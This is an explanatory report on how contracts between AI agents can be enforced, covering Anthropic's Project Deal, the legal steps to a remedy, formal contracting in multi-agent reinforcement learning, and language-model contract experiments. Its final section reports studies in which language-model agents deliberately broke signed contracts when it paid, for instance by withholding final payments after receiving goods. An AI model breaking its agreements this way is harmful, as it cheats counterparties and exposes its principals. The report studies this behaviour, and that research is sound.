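# Enforcing contracts between AI agents in the real world

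## What are contracts between AI agents, and what does it take to enforce one?

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human review. People and companies use AI agents to buy, sell and negotiate for them, and these agents have begun to deal with one another. The person or company that gives an agent its task is its principal, and the other side of the agreement is the counterparty. A contract between AI agents is an agreement that two agents reach for their principals, and enforcing it means making a side that fails to keep it perform or pay. Courts ordinarily enforce contracts between people, helped by deposits, banks and concern for reputation. It is much less clear how well these methods work when no person read the terms before they took effect.

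In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, let AI agents make such agreements in a week-long market for its employees' belongings in San Francisco. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each then got an agent with a $100 budget and instructions drawn from that conversation. The agents posted listings in Slack, the company's chat system, haggled in plain English and closed deals, and no employee could step in or approve a price. They made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. After the deals closed, the employees brought in the goods and handed them over in person.

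Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. The participants did not learn which until the end. The agents haggled in the same way in all four runs and closed 782 deals, but only the 186 in the run that counted were real. They were real because Anthropic had promised its staff beforehand that they would get to go through with the trades. Anthropic paid out each person's budget as a gift card after the experiment, adding what the person had sold and subtracting what they had bought, so no buyer could refuse to pay. Delivery depended on goodwill among colleagues, and Anthropic mentions nobody who went back on a trade.

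Project Deal was a very easy test of enforcement, because the participants were volunteers, the median item cost $12, and everyone worked for the organisation that ran the market. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. Project Deal belongs at the easy end, where one organisation governs every agent. In the middle, several organisations share a marketplace under agreed rules, and at the far end agents meet over public infrastructure with no authority in charge. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, was larger and more controlled but still took place inside one company. Most enforcement problems arise when the two principals don't share an employer.

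### Two words with two meanings each

Economists and machine-learning researchers use the word "contract" differently from lawyers. In economics, a contract is roughly a rule that changes incentives. Researchers who train several AI agents together in a simulation use the term "formal contract" for a rule the agents have accepted that moves reward between them depending on what happens. For example, an agent that takes more than its share of water might lose five points to its neighbour. The simulator makes the transfer, and the agent can't withhold the points. In law, a contract is a promise that a court will uphold. When someone breaks it, no transfer happens automatically. The injured party has to notice, complain and perhaps sue, and may still get nothing.

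The legal meaning of "contract" is also narrower than the everyday meaning of "deal". In Project Deal, one agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, another agent accepted, and the humans went through with it. But English and American courts generally enforce an informal promise only if the other side gives something in return, so if the owner had changed her mind, a court most likely would not have enforced the promise.

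"Agent" causes more confusion. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term for AI systems that plan and carry out dealings with the open-ended world outside the chat window: they can ring someone up, for instance, or order goods from a website. A lawyer's agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, give the examples of an estate agent who negotiates the purchase of a house and a bar manager who orders supplies for the bar. Such an agent owes the principal loyalty and can end up in court for betraying it. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Stern and Greenwood put it flatly: it is software, so it can neither enter an agreement itself nor bear liability for one. It can, however, form a contract for its user, which they regard as settled under the Uniform Electronic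 Transactions Act, a model statute that almost every US state has adopted. (To muddle things further, the company that supplies the software may turn out to be the customer's agent in the legal sense.)

In Project Deal, for example, one participant told their agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf, but some person or company legally owns them.

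When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean only that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. We can use "promise" in the same way, for a message from an AI agent that would count as a promise if a person had sent it. We then have to find out by experiment whether the agent's later behaviour matches the message.

### From promise to remedy

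Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a startup whose market-research agent contracts to buy non-public data from a provider that then fails to deliver. Suppose, using invented figures, that the startup's agent and the provider's agent agree on $2,000 for "twelve months of retail price data", due by Friday, and the startup's agent pays at once. On Friday the provider sends a file with only seven months of data. Six things have to go right before the startup recovers any money.

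Enforcement first requires a valid agreement, with terms definite enough for a judge to apply. The messages between the two agents look like an offer and an acceptance, but the provider might reply that its agent sold a running feed, which will eventually reach twelve months. Neither company's staff took part in the conversation, so nobody can testify to what they understood by the phrase. Anthropic wrote after Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong if Stern and Greenwood are right about the American statute. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, which presents a paper by the arbitration body's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman, is more careful. It predicts that courts will apply existing doctrines, which nobody designed for autonomous agents, and that the results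 will probably be costly and hard to predict. AAA-ICDR earns its income from an alternative to courts, so it has some interest in that forecast, but the forecast still describes the problem better than the claim that no legal frameworks exist.

The agreement must also bind a person or company, because AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, and the startup cannot sue the provider's software. The startup needs to know which company to sue, and that company must be answerable for what the software agreed to. Whether it is answerable is a legal question with several competing answers. To identify the company, Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to a particular agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private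 and release it only if there is a dispute that requires it. As of 2025, when they wrote, many online services could tie a user's agent to an account, though sometimes only to a pseudonym, but no comparable system existed for agents dealing directly with each other.

A name does not show how much the principal authorised an agent to do. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has considered giving agents digitally signed documents that verify the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares this with the mandate in French law, which since 1804 has let one person authorise another to act in their name, within the limits of the mandate. Clubic concedes that the comparison is imperfect because the holder of a French mandate is a person.

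The startup must also prove the breach. It knows that it received only seven months of data, but a judge needs evidence. Lawyers and economists call a fact "verifiable" if a party can prove it to an outsider. The startup has its own log of the conversation and its own copy of the file, but it could have altered both. *Agentic Commerce Is Coming*, Consumer Finance Monitor's summary of an interview with McCormack and Hoffman, lists the difficulty of showing what an AI agent actually agreed to among the main open problems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes one remedy under discussion, in which each side's control software signs its own record of every significant act and the two records are compared. Where the records differ, the system logs the discrepancy against both principals. This would settle what the agents wrote to each other, but it would be less useful in a dispute over what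 "twelve months" meant.

Once the startup has its evidence, it needs a forum, meaning a court or an arbitrator with power to decide the case. If the two companies are in different countries and their agents never chose a jurisdiction, they will first have to argue about where the case should be heard. An arbitrator can normally act only if the parties agreed to arbitration. The sum is also small, and a lawyer could use up $2,000 on preliminaries, so many breaches of this size go unpunished even among humans. McCormack and Hoffman expect AI agents to change this in one respect, because software can repeat the same error across thousands of transactions, which makes a class action, in which many claimants sue together, worth a law firm's time.

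The forum must then grant a remedy, which is what the injured party can get after a breach. For ordinary goods, the remedy is usually money. If the startup can buy the missing five months elsewhere for $1,100, a court would tend to award about that much, because the aim is to put the buyer in the position it would have been in if the seller had performed. A contract can also set the sum in advance, so that no one has to calculate it later.

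Finally, the provider must have assets the startup can reach, because a judgment is worth very little if there is nothing to collect. The method of payment also affects how the startup can recover its money. If its agent paid by card, the card company may reverse the charge without any court. If it paid in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers tie their value to a currency such as the dollar, the transfer may be impossible to undo, and the startup has to go after the provider's other assets.

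The startup collects only if all six steps go well, so even modest doubts about each one matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 90% chance of going well, independently of the others. The startup would then collect about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power), making its $1,100 claim worth about $580 before costs. Because the chances multiply, a fix for one step, such as better logs, helps less than its inventors tend to hope when the counterparty is anonymous or broke.

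### Legal, technical and informal enforcement

The six steps describe legal enforcement, in which a court, or an arbitrator whose award a court will uphold, makes a party perform or pay. For example, a homeowner might sue a builder who took a deposit and never did the work. The court acts only after something has gone wrong, using evidence that people gather afterwards.

Technical enforcement uses software, or control over the assets, to carry out the terms or block a breach. A car-park barrier, for example, lifts only after the driver has paid, so nobody has to sue the driver. For the data purchase, the obvious tool is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the $2,000 until the agreed conditions are met. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a related but more elaborate system, in which both sides sign a formal contract and a program run by a third party they trust checks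 a proof before it allows any action. The program can hold a payment until the provider's agent proves that the work is complete, then release it without asking the client again. The paper proves that the contract's constraints hold whatever the agents attempt, even if they are malicious. People still have to specify what counts as "complete". A check that the file covers twelve months would have stopped the short delivery, but it would also pass twelve months of invented prices unless the contract required some test of their accuracy.

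Informal enforcement is pressure from reputation, repeated dealing or exclusion. A plumber comes back to fix a leaking joint for free because the customer talks to the neighbours. The startup could stop buying from the provider and warn others off. This costs almost nothing and needs no judge, so it can work on facts that the startup knows but could never prove. But it only works if the provider keeps the same name. Chan and colleagues point to the "Sybil attack", in which one person creates many false identities to undermine a network. An operator who can keep starting new agents under new names has little reason to protect an old one's reputation.

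Most commerce mixes these kinds of enforcement. In Project Deal, the gift-card accounts enforced payment technically, while the prospect of meeting the other person at lunch gave people a reason to deliver.

### Why a promise needs enforcement

An agent will act on a promise only if it expects the other agent to keep it. Suppose the full data set is worth $3,000 to the startup and costs the provider $500 to prepare. At a price of $2,000, the startup gains $1,000 from an honest trade and the provider gains $1,500. But if the provider takes the money and sends nothing, it gains $2,000. A startup that expects this will not pay first, and the provider has the same reason not to deliver first. The trade does not happen, and the agents lose $2,500 of combined benefit, even though both could say they agreed to the deal. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does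 best by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Enforcement solves the problem if it makes cheating cost the provider more, on average, than the $500 it saves by not preparing the data. The startup can then pay first even if it doesn't trust the provider's intentions.

Enforcement against AI agents also depends on who bears the penalty. Kolt doubts that threats such as disabling an agent or confiscating its assets would reliably deter it, because its motivations may differ markedly from those of a person or a corporation. Legal enforcement mostly avoids this problem by taking money from the principal. The penalty then affects the agent's behaviour only through the principal, who can instruct the agent differently or stop using it. In a simulation, the penalty directly reduces the reward that the agent learns from.

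## How do contracts work in multi-agent simulations?

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has given the fullest account of contracts that act directly on an agent's reward. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) introduced the method, called formal contracting. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) presented it at a conference on autonomous agents in *Get It in Writing*, and Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) extended it in a journal article, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. These contracts succeed in simulation without anyone having to enforce them, which raises the question of what could replace the simulator when agents trade in the real world.

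The work is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share a simulated environment and learn by trial and error. After each action, an agent receives a numerical reward, and it gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Its reward does not include the other agents' rewards, so it learns to ignore their interests.

In Cleanup, one of the test environments, agents move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Removing waste from the river doesn't change an agent's points, but it takes time away from eating. Selfish agents therefore all go after the apples, the river fills with waste, and the apples stop growing. If one agent cleaned while the other ate, they would get more apples in total, but the cleaner would get none of the benefit. A formal contract lets the eater commit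 in advance to giving the cleaner a small reward for each piece of waste it removes. The eater still gains, because the extra apples are worth more than the reward it gives away.

### The game, the equilibrium and the contract

Christoffersen and colleagues define their contracts for Markov games. A Markov game consists of a set of possible states, a starting state, the actions available to each agent, and rules that give the probability of each next state and each agent's reward. It also has a discount factor γ (gamma), at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In Cleanup, the state would include the positions of the agents, the apples and the waste. What happens next depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. Every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, so an agent's discounted total over an endless game can't exceed R_max/(1 − γ). If R_max is 1 and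 γ is 0.9, for example, the total can't exceed 10.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Christoffersen and colleagues measure a group's success by adding up all the agents' expected discounted rewards, and call a set of policies jointly optimal if no other set gives a higher sum. This measure does not depend on how the agents divide the sum.

Game theorists predict what selfish agents will do by looking for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Such an equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. In Cleanup, an agent could adopt a policy of never cleaning, even under a contract that would reward it well for cleaning. The other agent then gains nothing by proposing the contract, neither has a reason to change, and the river stays dirty. The threat is empty because the first agent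 would rather clean if the contract were in force. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each agent's policy to be a best reply from every state, including states the agents never reach.

In this setting, a contract is a function that assigns a list of transfers, one for each agent, to every combination of state and actions. It can also include a single transfer on signing. The transfers in each list must add up to zero, so a contract creates no reward, and any rise in the agents' total reward has to come from changed behaviour.

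One designated agent first proposes a contract from a given set, which the agents then accept or refuse. Any refusal cancels the contract, and the agents play the original game with its original rewards. If everyone accepts, the simulator makes the signing payment and starts the same game with the contract in force. At each step, an agent receives its ordinary reward plus or minus the transfer specified in the contract. It can still take any action it could have taken before. For example, an agent that signed a contract to be paid for cleaning can spend the whole game eating apples instead, but it will not be paid.

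### A fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest worked example in *Get It in Writing* is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The rewards are negative, so −1 is better than −2. The proposed contract's only term is that an agent that defects transfers 1.5 units of reward to the other.

| What the agents do | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
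|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| The first cooperates, the second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| The first defects, the second cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, defecting is the dominant choice, meaning that an agent does better by defecting whatever the other agent does. Against a cooperator it gets 0 instead of −1, and against a defector it gets −2 instead of −3. So both agents defect and get −2 each, although each would have got −1 if both had cooperated.

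Under the contract, a lone defector transfers 1.5 points to the cooperator, leaving both with −1.5. If both defect, the two transfers cancel. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is better by half a point in both cases, so it is now the dominant choice.

Defecting gains an agent exactly one point in either case, so any fine above 1 will work, not only 1.5, provided the agent is certain to pay it. With a fine of 0.9, the contract would be useless because defecting would still gain the agent 0.1 points.

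Both agents also have a reason to sign. If both accept, they get −1 each, but if either refuses, they play the original game and get −2 each. They are still as selfish as before, and neither has to trust the other's intentions. Neither ever pays the fine, because the threat of it deters them from defecting.

### Earlier ways for agents to commit themselves

Computer scientists have let software agents make commitments for decades. The contract net protocol, which dates from 1980, is mainly a way to divide up work. An agent with a task to hand out announces it, other agents bid, and the winner commits to completing it. A later idea, levelled commitment, lets an agent drop a task it has taken on if it pays the other side.

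Christoffersen and colleagues compare their method most closely with "binding contracts", in which agents commit to particular actions. They object that an agent will bind itself only if the agreed actions leave it better off under the game's original rewards. No agent in Cleanup would bind itself to clean, because cleaning earns nothing. The designer would also have to program cleaning by hand before an agent could promise it, whereas a payment gives the agent a reason to learn it.

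Another approach, gifting, lets agents transfer reward to each other at any time. It doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent whose river is already clean gains nothing by paying the cleaner. Earlier researchers had proved that gifting does not change the game's Nash equilibria. Under a formal contract, by contrast, the agents fix the payments before they act and cannot withdraw them afterwards. Christoffersen and colleagues call this a "soft commitment" because an agent can always depart from the plan, but loses reward if it does. This resembles levelled commitment, except that the contract sets a payment for every action instead of a single penalty for leaving.

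### Why selfish agents reach the best total

Theorem 3.1 in *Get It in Writing* extends the Prisoner's Dilemma result to every Markov game in which the agents can see the full state. If one agent proposes the contract, and the available contracts include every schedule of transfers up to R_max/(1 − γ), then every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracting is jointly optimal. Many results in game theory show that selfish agents can end up cooperating, but this one is stronger because it rules out any worse equilibrium.

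The proof starts with a limit on what the proposer can get. Each of the other agents can refuse and take what it would get without a contract, so a proposal that offers it less will fail. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest possible total payoff minus what the others would get by refusing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total is −2 and the other agent gets −2 if it refuses, so the proposer can get at most 0.

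One contract that reaches this limit is what economists call a forcing contract, which sets a penalty so heavy that only the agreed behaviour makes sense. It specifies a jointly optimal set of policies and fines any agent that departs from them. A fine of R_max/(1 − γ) equals the most an agent could earn in the rest of the game, so if rewards are never negative, it cancels any gain from deviating. The signing payment then shifts the benefit to the proposer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could keep the fine at 1.5 and add a signing fee of 1, payable to itself. Both agents would cooperate. The other agent would end up with −2, exactly what it gets by refusing, and the proposer with 0.

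If the other agent gets −2 either way, it is indifferent and could refuse. Suppose it refuses whenever the fee is exactly 1. The proposer could then ask for 0.99, which the agent would strictly prefer to accept. But 0.999 would be better for the proposer, and 0.9999 better still. Since there is no highest fee below 1, the proposer has no best reply, so this cannot be an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, therefore, the agent accepts the full fee.

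The proposer gets whatever remains of the total after the others have received their refusal values. It can't change those values, so it does best by choosing a contract that makes the total as large as possible. The proposer's selfish choice therefore also serves the group's interest. The others gain nothing compared with refusing, which Christoffersen and colleagues concede is clearly unfair in some settings.

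A forcing contract must also fine the right agent, so in general its transfers have to depend on what every agent did in every state. Eight agents with five possible actions each can act in 390,625 combinations, and the contract would have to list transfers for all of them. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the contract can be much simpler if deviations are "detectable", meaning that the next state is enough to identify who departed from the plan. No state that can follow when everyone complies may also follow when one agent deviates, and no two agents' deviations may lead to the same state. The contract can then set the fine by comparing the states before and after, without a record of the actions.

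Real transactions often fail this test. If a buyer orders twelve months of price data but ends up with a file covering only seven, the seller may have sent only part of the data, or the buyer's own software may have interrupted the download. The file alone can't show which of them to fine.

Haupt and colleagues prove that richer sets of contracts lead to higher total reward even when agents observe only part of the state. This conclusion is weaker than that of Theorem 3.1, because the higher total may not be the highest possible. The result also still assumes that transfers of reward are binding.

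The restriction to one proposer is harder to relax. Christoffersen and colleagues show that with two or more proposers, some equilibria fall short of the best possible total payoff. An agent may use its own contract to steer the game into states where it would do well by refusing the other agent's later proposal, so the other agent has to offer it more. People do something similar when they get an outside job offer before asking for a rise. The interviews strengthen their position but produce nothing useful for anyone. The theorem therefore doesn't cover bargaining in which both sides make offers, which excludes most of the deals that AI agents are likely to make for people, including those in Project Deal.

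### What the trained agents learned

Learning agents may not find the equilibria that a theorem describes, so Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five independent runs of each set-up.

| Game | Selfish temptation | What the contract transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | A fine for defecting, divided among the other agents |
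| Public Goods | Invest nothing and share in what others invest | A charge for every unit an agent fails to invest |
| Harvest | Eat the last apples in a patch, where they grow back slowly | A charge for every apple eaten in a sparse patch |
| Cleanup | Eat apples and leave the river dirty | A payment for every piece of waste removed |
| Emergency Merge | Reach a road junction ahead of an ambulance | A payment from the ambulance to cars that stay behind it, and to the ambulance from cars that don't |

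In each game, the researchers wrote the contract's rule and the agents chose only the size of the transfer. In Public Goods, every unit invested returns 1.2 units, which all the agents share equally. With two agents, an investor gets back 0.6 of each unit and loses 0.4, so charging an agent more than 0.4 for each unit it withholds makes full investment worthwhile. With eight agents, the investor gets back only 0.15, so the charge has to exceed 0.85. The agents could choose any charge up to 1.2.

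Emergency Merge shows why contracts sometimes need payments. The ambulance loses 100 points for every step it is delayed, while a car loses only 1, and the cars can move at most a quarter as fast as the ambulance. The group does best if the cars hold back, but the cars lose points by doing so and would never commit to it without compensation.

The researchers compared contracting with three alternatives. In separate training, each agent pursued its own reward. In gifting, agents could give reward away at any step. In joint training, one central controller chose every agent's actions to maximise the total reward, which removes the conflict of interest.

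The first method tried was a standard learning algorithm, applied unchanged to the games with contracting. It worked in the simple games but did badly in Harvest and Cleanup with larger groups, probably because agents need a long time to learn how to behave under any particular contract. Early in training, they respond badly even to a good contract, so the proposer rates the contract as poor and stops proposing it.

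Their remedy was a training method called MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning). For the first 90% of training episodes, MOCA picks contracts at random and imposes them without asking the agents, so that the agents learn how to play under both good and bad terms. It then freezes that behaviour and uses the remaining 10% to teach the agents which contracts to propose and accept. In this last phase, MOCA counts only the votes of two sampled agents other than the proposer, because requiring all eight agents to agree would leave too few contracts in force to learn from.

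In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracting reached the highest possible total reward with two, four and eight agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, it produced far more total reward than separate training or gifting. In the three more complex games, MOCA almost always did at least as well as joint training, and often much better. It could do better without exceeding the theoretical optimum because the central controller used in joint training often failed to find the best plan in the time allowed. The controller had a harder learning problem, since the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

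MOCA also had weaknesses. In Public Goods, joint training did better than MOCA, especially with larger groups, though joint training did not beat the standard algorithm with contracts. The best behaviour in that game is simply to invest everything, so agents gain by concentrating early on promising contracts, and MOCA's random sampling wastes effort. In Harvest and Cleanup with only two agents, MOCA had little or no advantage over joint training. In Harvest, even separately trained agents did about as well. The grid was large enough for two agents to avoid interfering with each other, so there was hardly a dilemma to solve.

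How far these results carry over depends mostly on who writes the contract. The theorem assumes an enormous set of possible contracts, but in the experiments the researchers had already identified the harmful behaviour and set a penalty for it. In Harvest, for example, they defined a patch as sparse if an apple had fewer than four others within a radius of five. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the contracts by hand and regard this as the main obstacle to tackling larger problems. A richer set of contracts would let agents find terms that nobody had foreseen, but they would also have to explore more before finding good ones.

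### What the simulator supplies free of charge

A person can break a contract by not doing what they promised, and can then also fail to pay the penalty. Under formal contracting, an agent can still choose to defect, but it can't avoid the penalty. An agent that defects and loses 1.5 in reward, for example, has fully complied with the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues write that there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because each agent maximises a reward that the contract has already modified.

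These contracts depend on perfect observation. The simulator holds the exact state of the game and every agent's actions in memory, and the contract refers directly to those facts. The simulator counts the apples in the patch, so nobody has to produce logs or argue about what "sparse" means.

Payment is also certain in a simulation, because the program makes every transfer itself. In the real world, somebody would have to move money out of an account the seller controls to refund a startup that never received all the data it paid for.

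A signed contract also stays in force until the game ends. An agent cannot leave halfway through, start again under a new name, or move to another country.

Finally, the agents have unlimited liability. The forcing contract may fine an agent as much as it could earn in the rest of the game, and the agent can always pay, because a reward is just a number and can fall below zero. A company stops paying anyone once its bank balance falls far enough. Suppose that a data seller has only $300 and saves $500 by not preparing the file. A threatened fine of $2,000 then deters the seller no more than a fine of $300 would, so it still gains by cheating.

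The theorem concerns what selfish agents would agree to if enforcement were perfect, so none of this is a flaw in it, but it doesn't cover imperfect enforcement. *Get It in Writing* says in its introduction that it will discuss how such contracts could be applied and enforced in the real world, but its closing discussion covers the single proposer, fairness and larger problems, not enforcement. Christoffersen's *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* describes the method as giving agents "the software infrastructure to precommit" to changed incentives, but outside a simulation someone has to build that infrastructure.

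### Contracts between language-model agents

Later researchers have applied formal contracting to agents that run on large language models, the kind people now use for trading. These agents receive their goals in words and are not retrained during the game, so a contract can influence them only if they understand its terms and take them into account.

*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, 2024) was an early attempt to give language-model agents in the video game Minecraft a way to form contracts and a mechanism for judging them. Preliminary experiments suggested that contracts improved the results.

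*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with six language models and four social dilemmas. Its Prisoner's Dilemma is the one in the table above with three points added to every reward, so the same fine of 1.5 would solve it. Without any help, both large and small models defected throughout. The researchers then tried four remedies: repeated play with the same partner, letting players see each other's past conduct, letting them delegate the decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows, and letting them sign contracts with zero-sum payments. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Cooperation also increased when the researchers simulated a population in which the more profitable models spread, whereas such pressure favours defectors in an ordinary social dilemma.

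Tewolde and colleagues also prove a theorem, though a more modest one than Theorem 3.1. For any equilibrium of the original game and any outcome that every player would prefer to it, each of the four remedies has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives players the rewards of the better outcome. Rational players can therefore cooperate, but bad equilibria may also exist.

In both the MIT experiments and their Minecraft successor, the contract's form was largely fixed in advance. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) wanted agents to work out more of the terms themselves. In their game, two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each square uses up a chip of its own colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and the goal. A player scores 20 points for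 reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. On some boards both players need the other's chips to finish, and on others only one does.

Before moving, the players can negotiate a contract in ordinary language. In one version, another language model converts their agreement into structured data listing who will supply chips for which squares. Once both players approve it, the game transfers the chips automatically. If a player no longer has a chip it promised, its score immediately drops to zero, so players can become insolvent but can't escape the penalty. In another version, the agreement isn't converted into data. A judge model rereads the whole negotiation at every turn and decides whether the proposed move falls under the agreement, so enforcement depends on the judge's interpretation. In the third version, which is closest to formal contracting, players promise each other up to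 20 of the points they get for finishing, and the game transfers the points at the end. On a board where only one player needs help, the weaker player can offer points for the stronger one's cooperation, much as the ambulance compensates the cars.

Wyse and colleagues found that such contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. The program still carried out the terms, even where a model had to interpret them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), by contrast, agents could break the contracts they had signed, and did so when it suited them.

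## Do AI agents keep their agreements when nothing forces them to?

AI agents often break agreements that nothing forces them to keep, at least when their instructions mention only profit. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tested agents in ContractSim, a simulation in which two sides negotiate a supply contract in plain English and then carry it out over eleven weeks, with no court or program to enforce the terms. The agents broke their contracts in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role, even though the other side was keeping its part. Project Deal, a market in which agents struck the bargains but people delivered the goods, could not show whether agents carry out the contracts they sign.

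### A catering contract without a court

In the main version of ContractSim, a customer with $200 hires a caterer to supply pizza, pasta and soup. Deliveries are due in the five even-numbered weeks and payments in the six odd-numbered ones, so the last payment is due after the last delivery. The caterer has to buy mozzarella, basil and tomatoes, and only the caterer knows their prices. In the most uncertain settings, a coin toss sets the price of each ingredient every production week, as little as half an order may arrive, and some of the stock may spoil. The two sides have up to 50 rounds to reach agreement. After that they can't talk or renegotiate, and either can stop paying or delivering.

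The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as both caterer and customer. They instructed the caterer to maximise its profit, and the customer to maximise the money it had left plus the value it placed on the food.

To separate promise-keeping from negotiating skill, the researchers paired the models with scripted partners under 180 ready-made contracts. The compliant partner always tries to keep the contract. The exploitative partner never pays or never delivers. The conditional partner keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it. They also calculated what a conditional partner would have earned in the model's place, as a benchmark for honest play. The table shows how the models treated the conditional partner.

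| Model and role | Games with an unprovoked breach | Deliberate share of classified breaches | Average result compared with honest play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27% | 90% | $3 better |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44% | 96% | $12 better |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90% | 95% | $22 better |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 42% | 89% | $5 better |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 16% | 28% | $8 worse |
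| GPT-5.6 Sol, caterer | 29% | 50% | $6 better |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol made 83% of its payments but still broke the contract in nine games out of ten, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the food. As a caterer in one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped, reasoning that it would lose less by forfeiting the payment than by doing the work.

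Some breaches were accidents. About two-thirds of Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, in which it meant to deliver but had, for example, run short of ingredients or cash. Even the scripted caterer failed in 2.8% of games, through bad luck. The figures for deliberate breach are rougher than the breach rates, because they come from another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which read each agent's reasoning once and labelled it. Of the 162 breaches GPT-5.6 Sol committed as a customer, Claude Opus 5.5 could not classify 63 because they came with no usable reasoning.

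The difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain the breaches either. The researchers varied the terms so that a careful caterer had a 55% to 95% chance of fulfilling the contract, and the models broke the easy contracts about as often as the hard ones.

Agents may cause more accidental breaches when they write their own contracts. The researchers ran 162 negotiations between the models, and 159 ended in agreement. Without uncertainty, some of the contracts were as good as any the two sides could have reached. In one highly uncertain setting, where the caterer also had little capital and the customer placed a low value on the food, only 3 of the 9 model pairings agreed on contracts that left both sides better off on average than no deal. Across all settings, 15% of the deals left at least one side worse off. A simple scripted negotiator, which starts with high demands and lowers them as the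 deadline approaches, did better than the models.

None of the models' contracts included a fallback clause, such as one letting the caterer make up a missed delivery the following week. When the researchers suggested such clauses, the models added them, but this did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

### One sentence in the prompt

The researchers then reran the games with an extra instruction. One version told the agent to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. Another told it that the game would repeat and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one. With instructions like these, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Mentioning future business was enough to reduce breaches, even though the game did not repeat.

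Keeping the contracts cost the agents money. With both instructions in place, customers' results fell towards the benchmark for honest play, as expected once they stopped cheating. Caterers' results fell well below that benchmark, so they may have become too cautious, for instance by buying more ingredients than they needed.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt is an easy remedy, but the principal decides whether to include it, and the counterparty can't see the prompt. A principal who leaves it out may profit, as the table shows, and can do so without being dishonest. Someone who tells an agent to get the best value for money, and never thinks about breach, has given it much the same instructions as the customers in ContractSim.

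The agents' behaviour also changed with details that didn't affect their incentives. The researchers rewrote one highly uncertain catering game as a hotel cleaning contract, with every sum multiplied by 100, and as an AI computing contract, with every sum multiplied by 1,000. Across both roles and all scripted partners, Claude Opus 5's rate of unprovoked breach was 32% in catering, 44% in hotel cleaning and 57% in AI computing. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58% to 63% and then 70%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's hardly changed. The story and the sums changed together, so either could have caused the differences.

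The 90% figure therefore doesn't predict how deployed agents will behave. The agents in ContractSim faced no risk of a lawsuit or bad review, and nothing in their original instructions suggested that a breach mattered. A purchasing agent acts for a named company with a bank account, and its instructions may well mention the law and the company's reputation. The result does show that a signed contract alone is not enough to make these models do what they agreed to.

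### Promises between unequal agents

Wyse and colleagues compared promises that agents could break with contracts they couldn't. In one version of CT-Bench, their board game with coloured chips, a player can promise to supply a chip when its partner later reaches a square of that colour. The player can then refuse, or may already have spent the chip.

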